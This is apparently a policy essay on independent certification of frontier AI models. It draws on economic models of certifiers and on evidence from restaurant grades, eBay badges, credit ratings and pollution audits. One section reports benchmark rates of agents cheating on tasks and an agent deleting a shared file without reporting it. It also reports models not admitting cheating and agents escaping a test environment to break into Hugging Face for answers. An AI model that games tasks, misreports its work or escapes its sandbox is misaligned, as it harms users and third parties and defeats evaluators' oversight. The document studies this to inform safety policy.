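Celik and Strausz's main result is more directly relevant to inspecting internals. They distinguish between what a seller already knows and what only a new test could discover. In their model, a monopoly certifier fully reveals the seller's private knowledge but produces too little new information. The certifier publishes a list of prices, and a seller shows its confidence by the price it chooses. This arrangement is fragile because every seller is indifferent between the prices, but Celik and Strausz show that a tiny amount of real testing gives sellers a strict reason to be honest.

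In the main example, trade creates a value of 1/4 with no certifier, 1/3 if the certifier only sorts sellers by price, and 1/2 if it tests every product perfectly. Yet the certifier earns the most, 1/3, by testing nothing. A seller who will probably fail won't pay much for a perfect test, so a certifier that charges everyone the same fee has to charge almost nothing to attract every seller. When the information is valuable enough, the certifier tests products, but it gives the most accurate tests to sellers who are already likely to be good.

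Even the developer doesn't know many of the facts that an inspection of a model's internals might uncover, so a monopoly certifier would tend to undersupply this information. Celik and Strausz suggest that governments could set minimum standards for testing, but warn that weaker sellers might then stop applying for certification. A compulsory scheme would prevent that.

### Who should pay the certifier

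Stahl and Strausz argue that sellers should pay for certification rather than buyers. They compare how much information each arrangement gives buyers, assuming that the certifier is honest. This assumption sets aside the main worry about seller-paid schemes, which is that sellers have an interest in a lenient result.

In an illustrative version of their model, a product is worth 100 to a buyer if it is good and 20 if it is bad. One seller in five can make the good version, which costs 40. The bad version costs nothing to make.

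If sellers pay for certification, a monopoly certifier charges 40. Good sellers get certified and sell at 100, bad sellers stay uncertified and sell at 20, and every product is sold. Buyers learn the quality of every product, including those nobody examined.

If buyers pay for certification, the certifier charges 20. Good sellers and a quarter of bad sellers set a price of 60, so half of the products at that price are bad. Buyers pay for an examination two-thirds of the time and otherwise buy without knowing whether the product is good. When they find that a product is bad, they don't buy it, so some trades that would have benefited both sides never happen.

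The certifier sets its price to create this uncertainty. Buyers pay most for an inspection when they are most uncertain, which is when products are evenly split between good and bad. Even so, the certifier earns an average of only 5.3 per product when buyers pay, compared with 8 when sellers pay, so a profit-seeking certifier would choose to charge sellers. Stahl and Strausz note that suppliers, rather than carmakers, request about 80% of the independent tests on car parts.

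Their result is less encouraging for a developer that wants to profit from safety. When sellers pay for certification, a good seller receives 100, spends 40 on production and 40 on the certificate, and keeps 20, the same profit it could have made by selling the bad version. A monopoly certifier can therefore inform buyers perfectly and still take the entire certification premium. Developers will gain from investing in safety only if something keeps the fee down, such as competition, a price cap or a non-profit certifier.

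Stahl and Strausz make an exception for certifiers whose subsidies or donations let them charge below cost. Buyers then do better to pay for the tests themselves, because occasional checks are enough to keep sellers honest, so fewer products need testing. *Consumer Reports*, which tests products and sells the results to the public, works roughly like this. Stahl and Strausz also accept that dishonesty could reverse their conclusion if it were much worse when sellers paid.

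### How precise a certificate should be

*Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) shows that a less precise certificate can leave the market better informed, because more sellers will apply for it. A pass-or-fail certificate could therefore leave buyers better informed than an exact safety score.

In this model, sellers don't know the quality of their own product until they pay for an examination, which suits AI better than Akerlof's used cars. A seller can hide a bad result, and buyers can't tell whether it took the examination. Suppose a product's worth to buyers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the seller's cost is 80% of that worth. If the certifier gives exact scores, its most profitable fee is 0.18, and about 56% of sellers pay it. Those who then score below 0.4 hide the result, so only about a third of all sellers show buyers a score.

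Now suppose that a regulator makes the certifier report exact scores only above 0.8 and give every other product the same low grade. The certifier's most profitable fee falls to 0.10, and every seller pays it. Only a fifth of products get an exact score, but buyers are better informed overall because no excellent product goes unexamined.

The certifier prefers exact scores because its revenue is the same in both cases, an average of 0.10 per seller, but with exact scores it has to examine only 56% of the products. It gains when buyers don't judge sellers harshly for disclosing no score, because an examination is worth more to a seller who can hide a bad result.

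Some real schemes fit this pattern. Asseyer and Weksler report that only about half of American municipal bonds carry a credit rating, on a scale with around 20 steps. Energy Star, which a government agency designed, has three grades, counting products without the label, and covers 96% of the American market for dishwashers. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen contrast Energy Star, which is voluntary and shows only that a product met a standard, with another American label, EnergyGuide, which is compulsory and gives the exact energy use. A compulsory scheme can be precise because sellers cannot opt out.

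These comparisons are suggestive at best, since bonds and dishwashers differ in many other ways. The economic model also treats quality as fixed. If developers could choose how safe to be, the less precise certificate might have a serious drawback, because raising an AI model's safety from 0.5 to 0.7 would earn its developer nothing.

### Harm to people who are not customers

None of these models includes externalities, which are harms to people outside the sale. Stahl and Strausz, for example, measure welfare as the sum of the gains to the seller, the buyer and the certifier. For AI, externalities could be most of the harm, especially in the kind of catastrophe that the FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent.

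Suppose that $30 million of safety work lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by five percentage points. The work is worth doing because it prevents $50 million of expected damage a year. But if only 5% of the damage would fall on the developer's customers, and they care only about their own losses, *V* is $2.5 million. The accurate certifier from the first example would then create a reward of $1.6 million, and even an error-free one could create at most $2.5 million. Customers would have to bear about 94% of the damage for the accurate certifier's reward to cover the $30 million.

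Better interpretability tools cannot fix this, because they improve only the factors that multiply *V* in the formula. Customers might pay more than their own losses justify if they care about other people or fear bad publicity from using a dangerous model. But a certifier that responds to demand will tend to examine what customers worry about, such as leaks of their data, before dangers to everyone else.

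Certification can also be worth more to sellers than to society. In Lizzeri's extreme case, developers pay almost $50 million each for a certificate that creates no value. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim show that certification can make a market worse off overall by causing trade in uncertified products to collapse. Some of those products may be good, but their makers cannot afford the fee. Small AI developers might end up in this position if large customers began to insist on a certificate.

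When the harm falls mainly on people who aren't the developer's customers, customers' willingness to pay can't supply the missing incentive for safety. In the accident example, $47.5 million of the $50 million in expected damage falls on them. Legal liability could make the developer pay for some of that damage.

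## Whether buyers reward a mark of quality

The last section assumed that customers would pay an extra $100 million a year for a model they knew to be safe. Economists have studied whether real customers pay more for certified products, using data on restaurants and eBay sellers. In both cases they followed the same businesses with and without a mark of quality, which helps to separate the effect of the mark from the quality of the business.

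### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to put hygiene grades in restaurant windows, and inspectors began issuing the cards in January 1998. They had inspected these restaurants for years, but the restaurants hadn't had to show customers the results. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. A restaurant that scored below 70 got a card showing its score.

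*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) combined three years of inspection results with tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Inspectors came at random times, so in the first months some restaurants had a card while similar ones were still waiting for theirs. The waiting restaurants served as a comparison group.

Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Where display was compulsory, the cards raised revenue by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and lowered it by about 1% at those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A brought in roughly $13,000 more in annual sales than a B. If a restaurant keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar after paying for food and staff, it could profitably spend at most $3,900 a year on getting from a B to an A.

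Some cities in the county took months to adopt the rule. Until they did, inspectors issued the same cards, but each restaurant could choose whether to display its own. Under this voluntary system, an A raised revenue by only 3.3%, and restaurants with a B or a C did not do significantly worse than those with an A. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers had heard the cards were compulsory, so they took a missing card to mean that the inspector hadn't come yet. Buyers could similarly assume that an uncertified AI developer was still waiting to be inspected if there were few certifiers and a long queue.

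The grade cards raised average inspection scores by 5.3% where display was compulsory and by 3.9% where it was voluntary. The second figure is surprisingly high, since a restaurant that could hide a bad grade had little to lose from getting one. Jin and Leslie warn that these restaurants may have been preparing for the compulsory rule, which most cities adopted within the year. If so, the voluntary result is weak evidence for how well a scheme would work if it stayed voluntary.

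Higher scores don't prove that kitchens were cleaner. After the cards arrived, unusually many restaurants scored exactly 90. Jin and Leslie think the most likely reason is that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A. They therefore checked hospital records and estimated that compulsory cards had cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators had cited this figure in 61% of the identified debates about introducing grades elsewhere. The researchers had wanted to use foodborne illness as a main outcome in a randomised trial of grading in Seattle, but realised that hospital admissions vary too much for a trial to detect even a 20% drop reliably. This made them wonder why the effect had been so clear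 in Los Angeles.

Ho and colleagues collected hospital data going back to 1983, whereas the original study's data started in 1995. The longer record showed that a very large salmonella outbreak had peaked in Southern California in 1994, and that illness was already falling when the grade cards were introduced. When they applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, which had not changed how they graded restaurants, they found almost the same apparent effect. Once they accounted for the outbreak and corrected the statistical model, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

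After Jin and Leslie replied, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) described what the two sides now agree on in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*. Jin and Leslie accept that the corrected model's results are more trustworthy and that illness fell about as much in neighbouring counties as in Los Angeles, but they argue that the benefits of grading may have spread to those counties. Handan-Nader and Ho object that Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles and that the decline began years before the grade cards were introduced. The main source of the outbreak seems to have been a single egg ranch, and California responded by tightening its rules for egg producers. This explains the regional drop much better than grade cards in one county do.

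Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. Customers did respond to the grades, then, and restaurants did get better ones, but it is unclear whether the food became any safer. Certified AI models could likewise sell better without causing fewer accidents, and this would be even harder to detect. Los Angeles County's 309 to 431 hospital admissions a year for these illnesses were too few for a clear answer, and severe AI accidents would presumably be much rarer.

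### The top-rated badge on eBay

In 2009 eBay began to put a "top-rated seller" badge on the listings of sellers with good sales records and few complaints. *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2014) used data from eBay's British site to measure what the badge was worth. Sellers gained and lost the badge abruptly, often while offering an identical item at an unchanged price. This produced 1.6 million natural experiments involving nearly 23,000 sellers. The data also recorded how often each listing appeared in search results, so the researchers could separate buyers' trust in the badge from the extra exposure that came with it.

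The badge raised the chance of a sale by 7%, and Elfenbein and colleagues estimate that buyers would pay about 7% more for an item that carried it. For a typical £14 item, buyers were equally likely to choose the version with the badge when it cost £0.89 more. In the first year, sellers with the badge earned an extra £26.8 million in total, or about £1,110 each.

In the formula from the last section, this 7% corresponds to *V* × (*m*₁ − *m*₀), the extra revenue from having a certificate. The figure for AI may differ, but 7% gives a sense of scale. A developer with $5 billion in revenue would gain $350 million a year by passing. If the certifier passed 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones, the reward for being safe would be $280 million. If it passed 60% of unsafe ones instead, the reward would be $105 million. Even a small premium could pay for a lot of safety work at the largest developers.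 For a developer with $50 million in revenue, the reward would be only $2.8 million with the more accurate certifier, and one of the more thorough audits that Brundage and colleagues propose could cost more than that.

The value of the badge varied a lot between markets. It was about 50% higher in product categories where few listings had a badge than in those where many did. It was almost twice as high where many sellers competed as where a few dominated. Sellers with a short record of customer feedback gained about 45% more from the badge than those with a long one. As more sellers in a category earned the badge, the other sellers sold less, especially those that already had it.

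A few famous companies sell most of the leading AI models, so these results suggest that a certificate would be worth less to them than to an unknown newcomer. The first developer to get one might gain an advantage, but it would shrink as rivals got certified too. However, fame may be a poorer substitute for a certificate in AI than on eBay. Customer feedback and the badge on eBay both largely reflect whether parcels arrive on time and as described. An AI developer's reputation depends mostly on what customers can see its models do, which is weak evidence about whether a model has a hidden goal.

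### What happened when eBay raised the bar

eBay's top-rated badge replaced one that was easier to earn, called Powerseller. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Raising the Bar*, used eBay's internal data to study the switch on its main site. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to about 4%. The new rule was the same in all of the 400 or so product categories, but fewer than a tenth of badged sellers fell short of it in some categories, and about half did in others. Hui and colleagues could therefore compare categories the change affected strongly with ones it barely affected.

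Making a badge harder to earn can raise the average quality of both the sellers who have it and those who don't, even if no seller improves. Imagine three sellers whose quality is 9, 6 and 3. If the first two have a badge, the average is 7.5 with a badge and 3 without. If only the first has one, the averages rise to 9 and 4.5. Consistent with this, when eBay's badge became stricter, prices rose for sellers who kept it and for those who had never had it, while relative prices fell for sellers who lost it.

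Hui and colleagues measured quality by the share of all a seller's transactions that ended in positive feedback, a figure buyers could not see. Over the six months after the change, the only existing sellers who improved significantly on this measure were those who had lost their badge, particularly those who won it back within three months. A pass-or-fail mark seems to give the strongest incentive to sellers just below the standard. An AI developer far below the standard, or comfortably above it, would have much less reason to change.

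Sellers had reasons beyond pressure from buyers to win the badge back, because it also brought a 20% discount on eBay's fees and a better position in search results. An AI certificate without such privileges might have a weaker effect.

New sellers responded too. In the categories that the change affected most, their average quality went up, and the best newcomers were better than before. The theory also predicts more very bad newcomers, because lacking a badge is a weaker sign of poor quality when most decent sellers lack one too. The 2019 data pointed in this direction, but the change among the worst newcomers was not statistically significant. In the American Economic Association's *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), Hui still mentions an increase in very bad newcomers as a likely side effect of stricter standards. He adds that a ride-hailing platform like Uber, which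 mostly needs to get rid of terrible drivers, might do better with a lower standard.

If one very dangerous model could do more harm than many mediocre ones, the worst models matter most for AI certification. With a very demanding certificate, buyers couldn't tell these models from respectable ones that had also failed to get it. If every serious developer could meet the standard, the lack of a certificate would be a warning, but the best developers would have no reason to exceed it. A certificate with several levels might avoid both problems.

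Hui and colleagues estimate that the stricter badge made eBay's customers about 2% better off on average. The AEA reports that the gains came mostly in markets with more complaints, where buyers may care more about quality.

### Why these marks worked

People eat out and shop online often, and they can easily switch restaurants or sellers. They saw the grade at the restaurant door or the badge on the listing while they were choosing, and they needed no expertise to understand it. Online shoppers can easily tell when a parcel is late or damaged. Diners usually can't see a dirty kitchen, but people in Los Angeles had just seen some on television. In both markets, the person who made a bad choice also bore most of the harm.

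Marks of quality have had weaker effects elsewhere. Ho and colleagues cite research in which report cards steered patients towards better nursing homes, but only slightly. Elfenbein and colleagues cite a study of child care in which certification barely affected demand when parents already had other information about quality. Families choose a nursing home or a nursery much less often than a restaurant, which may partly explain the weaker effects, though these markets differ in many other ways.

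Phillip Leslie, who co-wrote the restaurant study, also warned in an article from his business school, Stanford GSB (2005), that a single grade for health insurers would not mean the same thing to every buyer. Some people want the cheapest insurer and others want the best care at any price. AI buyers also differ, since a bank might call a model safe if it never leaks account details, while a school might care more about how it responds to a distressed teenager.

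AI models meet some of these conditions better than others. A programmer who picks a model from a menu in a coding tool is much like an eBay shopper, and could see a badge beside each name. A company that has built its software around one model would find it harder to switch. Many people don't choose a model, but use whichever one their employer or a favourite app provides. For them, a certificate would matter only if the employer or the app's maker cared about it.

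### Who would pay for a certified model

In the Digital Trust Council's report, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who want certification to succeed, concede that it may change little if buyers don't care enough. They say that price, convenience, speed or brand still drives many decisions.

In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. That suggests an independent certifier could be useful, but it doesn't show that anyone would pay for one, because people can distrust a whole industry and still buy its cheapest product.

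Papakonstantinou and colleagues' most encouraging precedent is SOC 2, an auditing standard for how well a service company protects its customers' data. No law required it, but it spread as corporate customers began to demand it from suppliers. Many of the same customers now buy AI. SOC 2 helps suppliers win contracts more than it lets them charge higher prices, though the threat of losing contracts can still be a strong incentive. Its success also doesn't show that companies would insist on safety for other people's sake, because SOC 2 protects the customer's own data.

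Investors don't buy models, but they decide which developers can afford to build them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital. Of these, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially. But only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Papakonstantinou and colleagues conclude that investors would reward responsible companies if they could recognise them.

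The survey is weak evidence for this. Reframe Venture, which ran it with two partners, promotes responsible investing and appealed for replies in its own newsletter when it had 50 of the 100 it hoped for. Investors who read that newsletter and responded are probably more sympathetic than most. Even if the 56 respondents had been a random sample, the margin of error on the 73% would be about plus or minus 12 percentage points. The Digital Trust Council also has an interest in the result because it advocates certification.

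Investors may also not act on their beliefs. ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* says venture capitalists struggle to apply their convictions about responsible AI to their decisions. UK Private Capital (2026) quotes the survey used in that article, but notes that talk of responsible investing "took a back seat" at a recent industry gathering, where the main themes were returns, resilience and sovereignty.

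### The differences a mark could reveal

AI models differ enough in safety that certification could help buyers tell them apart. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of models' results in its safety tests. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. The tracker rates models using behavioural tests but does not certify them.

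One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent might tamper with the program that scores its work, or reach its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The benchmark has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan has tested 20 models on it, repeating each variant five times.

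| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The small differences in this table may not mean much. Each score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, which is more than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models. The large differences can't come from a single scenario, since Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 to score 62.8%.

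Google made both the fourth model in the table and the worst one, so a buyer who relied on the company's name would learn little about either model. This supports certifying individual models, perhaps alongside the audits of whole companies that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reported cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. *最新安全评估报告*, by the Chinese journalist 茄子 (2026), lists the rates for five models on cybersecurity tasks, from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The range was probably narrow because all five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models also took the best seven places in Gray Swan's ranking. But Anthropic's models cheated less than OpenAI's in the institute's test, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best in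 Gray Swan's. Both results may be right, since the models and tasks were different. A buyer choosing between the two companies would still need to know which test was more like the work they wanted done.

Customers would struggle to find any of this out themselves. One paper reports that the models did not always admit to cheating when the institute's researchers asked, and that reading a model's written reasoning did not reveal every case.

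Companies have good reason to care about cheating because it spoils work they have paid for. A firm might give agents 10,000 tasks a year and spend $50 repairing the damage each time one cheats. At the rates in the table, it would spend $40,000 a year on repairs with Gemini 4 Neon and $4,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra. It should be willing to pay up to $36,000 more a year for the second model, if the two were otherwise equal and cheated as often in real work as in the test.

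The tracker also measures how well a model's safeguards withstand people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. A single attack on the chemical safeguards has a 5.7% chance of success against Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra. This difference could matter far more to the world, but an ordinary business gains almost nothing from the stronger safeguards. They might even put some customers off if the model also refused harmless requests about chemistry.

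Cheating can also hurt outsiders. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The break-in put Hugging Face at risk rather than OpenAI's customers.

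According to InternetUA, the tracker is meant partly to help businesses judge the risk of using particular models. It is only a few days old, so it is too early to tell from sales figures whether businesses act on it. Later figures will be hard to interpret, because a customer who picks GPT-6.2 Astra may do so for its low cheating rate or because it does the job better. An online marketplace for models could find out whether the scores affect what customers buy by showing them to a random half of its customers and comparing the two halves' purchases.

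## Certifiers chosen and paid by the firms they judge

Under the FRONTIER Act and similar bills, AI developers would typically select and pay the IVOs that certify them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* treats this as a basic flaw in the design. A law Illinois passed in July 2026 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). By contrast, restaurants in Los Angeles could not pick their hygiene inspector, and eBay sellers could not take their records to another company for a better badge.

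### What extra attempts are worth

Suppose five certifiers are honest and equally skilled, each wrongly passes 10% of unsafe models, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that an unsafe model fails all five examinations is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A developer that can try all five certifiers and mention only a pass therefore has about a 41% chance of getting an unsafe model certified. Five is a realistic number because Connecticut's pilot scheme allows the state to approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs).

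Extra attempts also help safe models pass. The table uses the earlier formula for the reward for being safe, again assuming that half of all models are safe, that a safe model passes any one examination 90% of the time, and that *V* is $100 million a year. It also assumes that customers know how many certifiers a developer can try, but see only whether the developer has a certificate.

| Certifiers a developer can try | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass | Reward for being safe |
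|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | $64 million |
| 2 | 99% | 19% | $66 million |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 41% | $42 million |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 65% | $21 million |

A second attempt slightly increases the reward for safety, because most of the safe models that failed by mistake then pass. Further attempts mainly help unsafe models. If safety costs $30 million, the investment is no longer profitable once developers can try eight certifiers. Fees slightly offset this because unsafe developers spend more on examinations. With five certifiers charging $1 million each, an unsafe developer would spend an average of $4.1 million and a safe one $1.1 million.

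The result depends heavily on the assumption that certifiers' mistakes are independent. If every certifier used the same probe, a model that wrongly passed one inspection would pass them all, and a firm would gain nothing by trying five certifiers instead of one. The main attraction of regulatory markets is that certifiers compete to invent different methods, but this would probably make their mistakes more independent and shopping around more rewarding for firms.

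Requiring developers to disclose every certification attempt would remove most of the benefit of trying repeatedly. Customers who saw one pass and four failures would put the chance that the model was safe at about 0.1%, because a safe model would almost never fail four times out of five. Medical journals adopted a similar rule in 2005, when they began refusing to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance.

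### Certifiers that compete for customers

Certifiers know that firms compare them, and some may lower their standards to win business. The discussion so far has assumed that certifiers ignore each other.

Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, studied a firm that chooses among certifiers who differ in how much they favour firms over users. If users know how lenient each certifier is, the firm picks the most lenient one whose approval will still persuade them. Suppose that models' safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each certifier passes every model above its own minimum score. Users will buy from a famous developer if they expect a score of at least 0.6, but demand 0.9 from an unknown one. A certifier with a minimum of 0.2 passes models that average 0.6, which is enough for the famous developer. The unknown developer needs a certifier with a minimum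 of 0.8. The famous developer therefore gets its certificate 80% of the time and the unknown one only 20%.

In this model, the least trusted firms go to the toughest certifiers. This is a problem for AI because the companies with the most advanced models are also among the best known, so they have the least need for a strict certifier.

Buyers may not know how many certifiers a seller tried before choosing one. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) examined this problem in credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. The agencies in the model are honest, but a seller can see several ratings and show investors only the best, which investors take at face value. The resulting bias depends on how much the agencies disagree, which depends on how complex the product is.

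For example, suppose five certifiers score a model whose true score is 70. If their scores typically vary by 2 points (one standard deviation), the highest of the five will average about 72. If they vary by 10 points, it will average almost 82. Inspections of a model's internals probably resemble the second case, since several explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well, as Sengupta and colleagues noted. A developer that could shop for scores might gain by making its models harder to interpret.

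Skreta and Veldkamp conclude that more competition among agencies would worsen the bias, whereas Lizzeri finds that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. The difference comes largely from their assumptions about buyers. Lizzeri assumes that buyers draw the right conclusion when a seller hides something, but many people did not do so in experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin.

### When reputation restrains a certifier

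A certifier that passes a bad product risks its reputation. Suppose that passing an unsafe model earns it an extra $1 million, while exposure would cost it $20 million in future profits. Leniency is then profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 5%. If competitors have already taken half of the certifier's future business, exposure would cost it only $10 million, and leniency is profitable if the chance of exposure is below 10%.

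*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models a similar trade-off. Agencies weigh fees against reputation, issuers can buy only the most favourable rating, and some investors trust whatever rating they see. Competition can then make the market less efficient, because a second agency gives issuers another chance to get a favourable rating. Agencies inflate ratings most during booms, when more investors are trusting and fewer borrowers default, so fewer mistakes come to light. Bolton and colleagues suggest that issuers should pay before they know the rating and that agencies should publish every rating.

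Reputation therefore works best when bad products fail soon and customers can trace the failure to the certifier. A certifier that vouched for an agent's honesty at everyday tasks might lose its reputation within weeks if the agent cheated often. But a hidden goal might not come to light before the developer replaces the model, which developers now do every few months. If the chance of exposure were 1%, the certifier in the example would need $100 million in future profits at stake before honesty became more profitable.

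### Credit ratings and exhaust tests

Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated this business for decades, until Fitch became a serious competitor in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Fitch's market share rose more in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn (2011) could study the effect of competition in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* Where Fitch gained more ground, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became worse at predicting which companies would default, and matched bond prices less closely. The decline in predictive accuracy suggests that the higher ratings did not merely reflect safer companies.

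Fitch did not choose its industries at random, however. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no sign that competition from Fitch inflated ratings once they accounted for lasting differences between industries. A new competitor can even be stricter than the incumbent. When S&P entered the market for rating American insurers, which A.M. Best had dominated, it required more financial strength than A.M. Best did for a comparable grade, according to Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012). Strong insurers wanted to stand out from weaker ones that already had good grades from A.M. Best. AI developers that are confident in their models' safety might want a stricter certifier for the same reason, if customers can tell it is stricter.

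Vehicle inspections are a clearer case, because the customer has little reason to want an honest result. A driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs, while the cleaner air mostly benefits other people. New York State licenses private garages to test exhaust emissions and caps what they can charge. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Since they could not compete freely on price, they seem to have competed on leniency.

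Thomas Hubbard found similar behaviour in California in 2002, where drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had previously passed them than to one that had failed them. Drivers needed no technical knowledge to find a lenient tester, since they only had to remember their last result. An AI developer that needs a new certificate for every model would likewise know how its previous certifiers had judged its earlier models.

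Neither set of garages risked much damage to its reputation, because nobody can trace smog to a particular test, and drivers who wanted a lenient test would not avoid a garage known for leniency. The same problem would arise with AI certificates whenever the harm falls on people who are not customers.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix such a system comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a private environmental auditor they chose and paid. It already limited how long an auditor could keep the same client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

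About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, so that an auditor gained nothing by pleasing a plant. Soon after the audits, staff from engineering colleges visited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

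Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Even if every violation the auditors reported was genuine, they had passed 52 of every 59 violators, a false-pass rate of 88%. A certificate with this error rate would be nearly worthless to buyers. If auditors passed every compliant plant, the reward under the earlier formula would be only about 5% of *V*.

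Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and were more truthful under the new one, so better auditors cannot explain the whole improvement. Plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they could not tell how much each contributed. Random assignment might have done little without the repeat measurements, for example. The plants also had more to fear than lost sales, because the reports were read by a regulator that could fine or close them. The experiment is strong evidence that auditors become more honest when their clients stop choosing and paying them, but it provides little evidence about whether customers would reward a cleaner plant.

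Auditors in Gujarat also had a fairly simple job, because the law set the limit and any competent engineer could repeat the measurement. No comparable limit exists for hidden goals in an AI model.

### Who counts as independent in AI

The companies that signed the White House accord promised to use independent auditors, but the accord does not define independence or specify who qualifies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could both keep this promise with assessments of very different rigour. An assessor might also have helped design the safeguards it later judges. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and could gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave independence undefined.

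American accounting law shows what a stricter definition could look like. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved misleading accounts, and Enron collapsed the next year. Congress then barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

In September 2026 Anthropic hired Accenture, a large consulting firm, to place evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has reasons beyond the evaluation to stay on good terms with a leading developer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent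 evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding.

Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture arguably meets the second condition, since even all of Anthropic's $1 billion would bring it about $200 million a year, less than half a percent of its revenue of around $70 billion. Enron's fees were also under 1% of Andersen's revenue, but they mattered far more to the Houston partners who handled the account. Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the evaluation, could be in a similar position.

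### Control over what evaluators publish

Companies can influence evaluators by controlling what they publish, as well as by paying them. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. A month later Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people who said that both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Proposals included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators placed at one company from working at a competitor at the same time.

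*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over publication in their talks with evaluators until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic seemed to have softened its position towards some evaluators by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the evaluators it already knows choose their own methods and decide what to publish, though it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new ones while they learn how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose when it has made large cuts.

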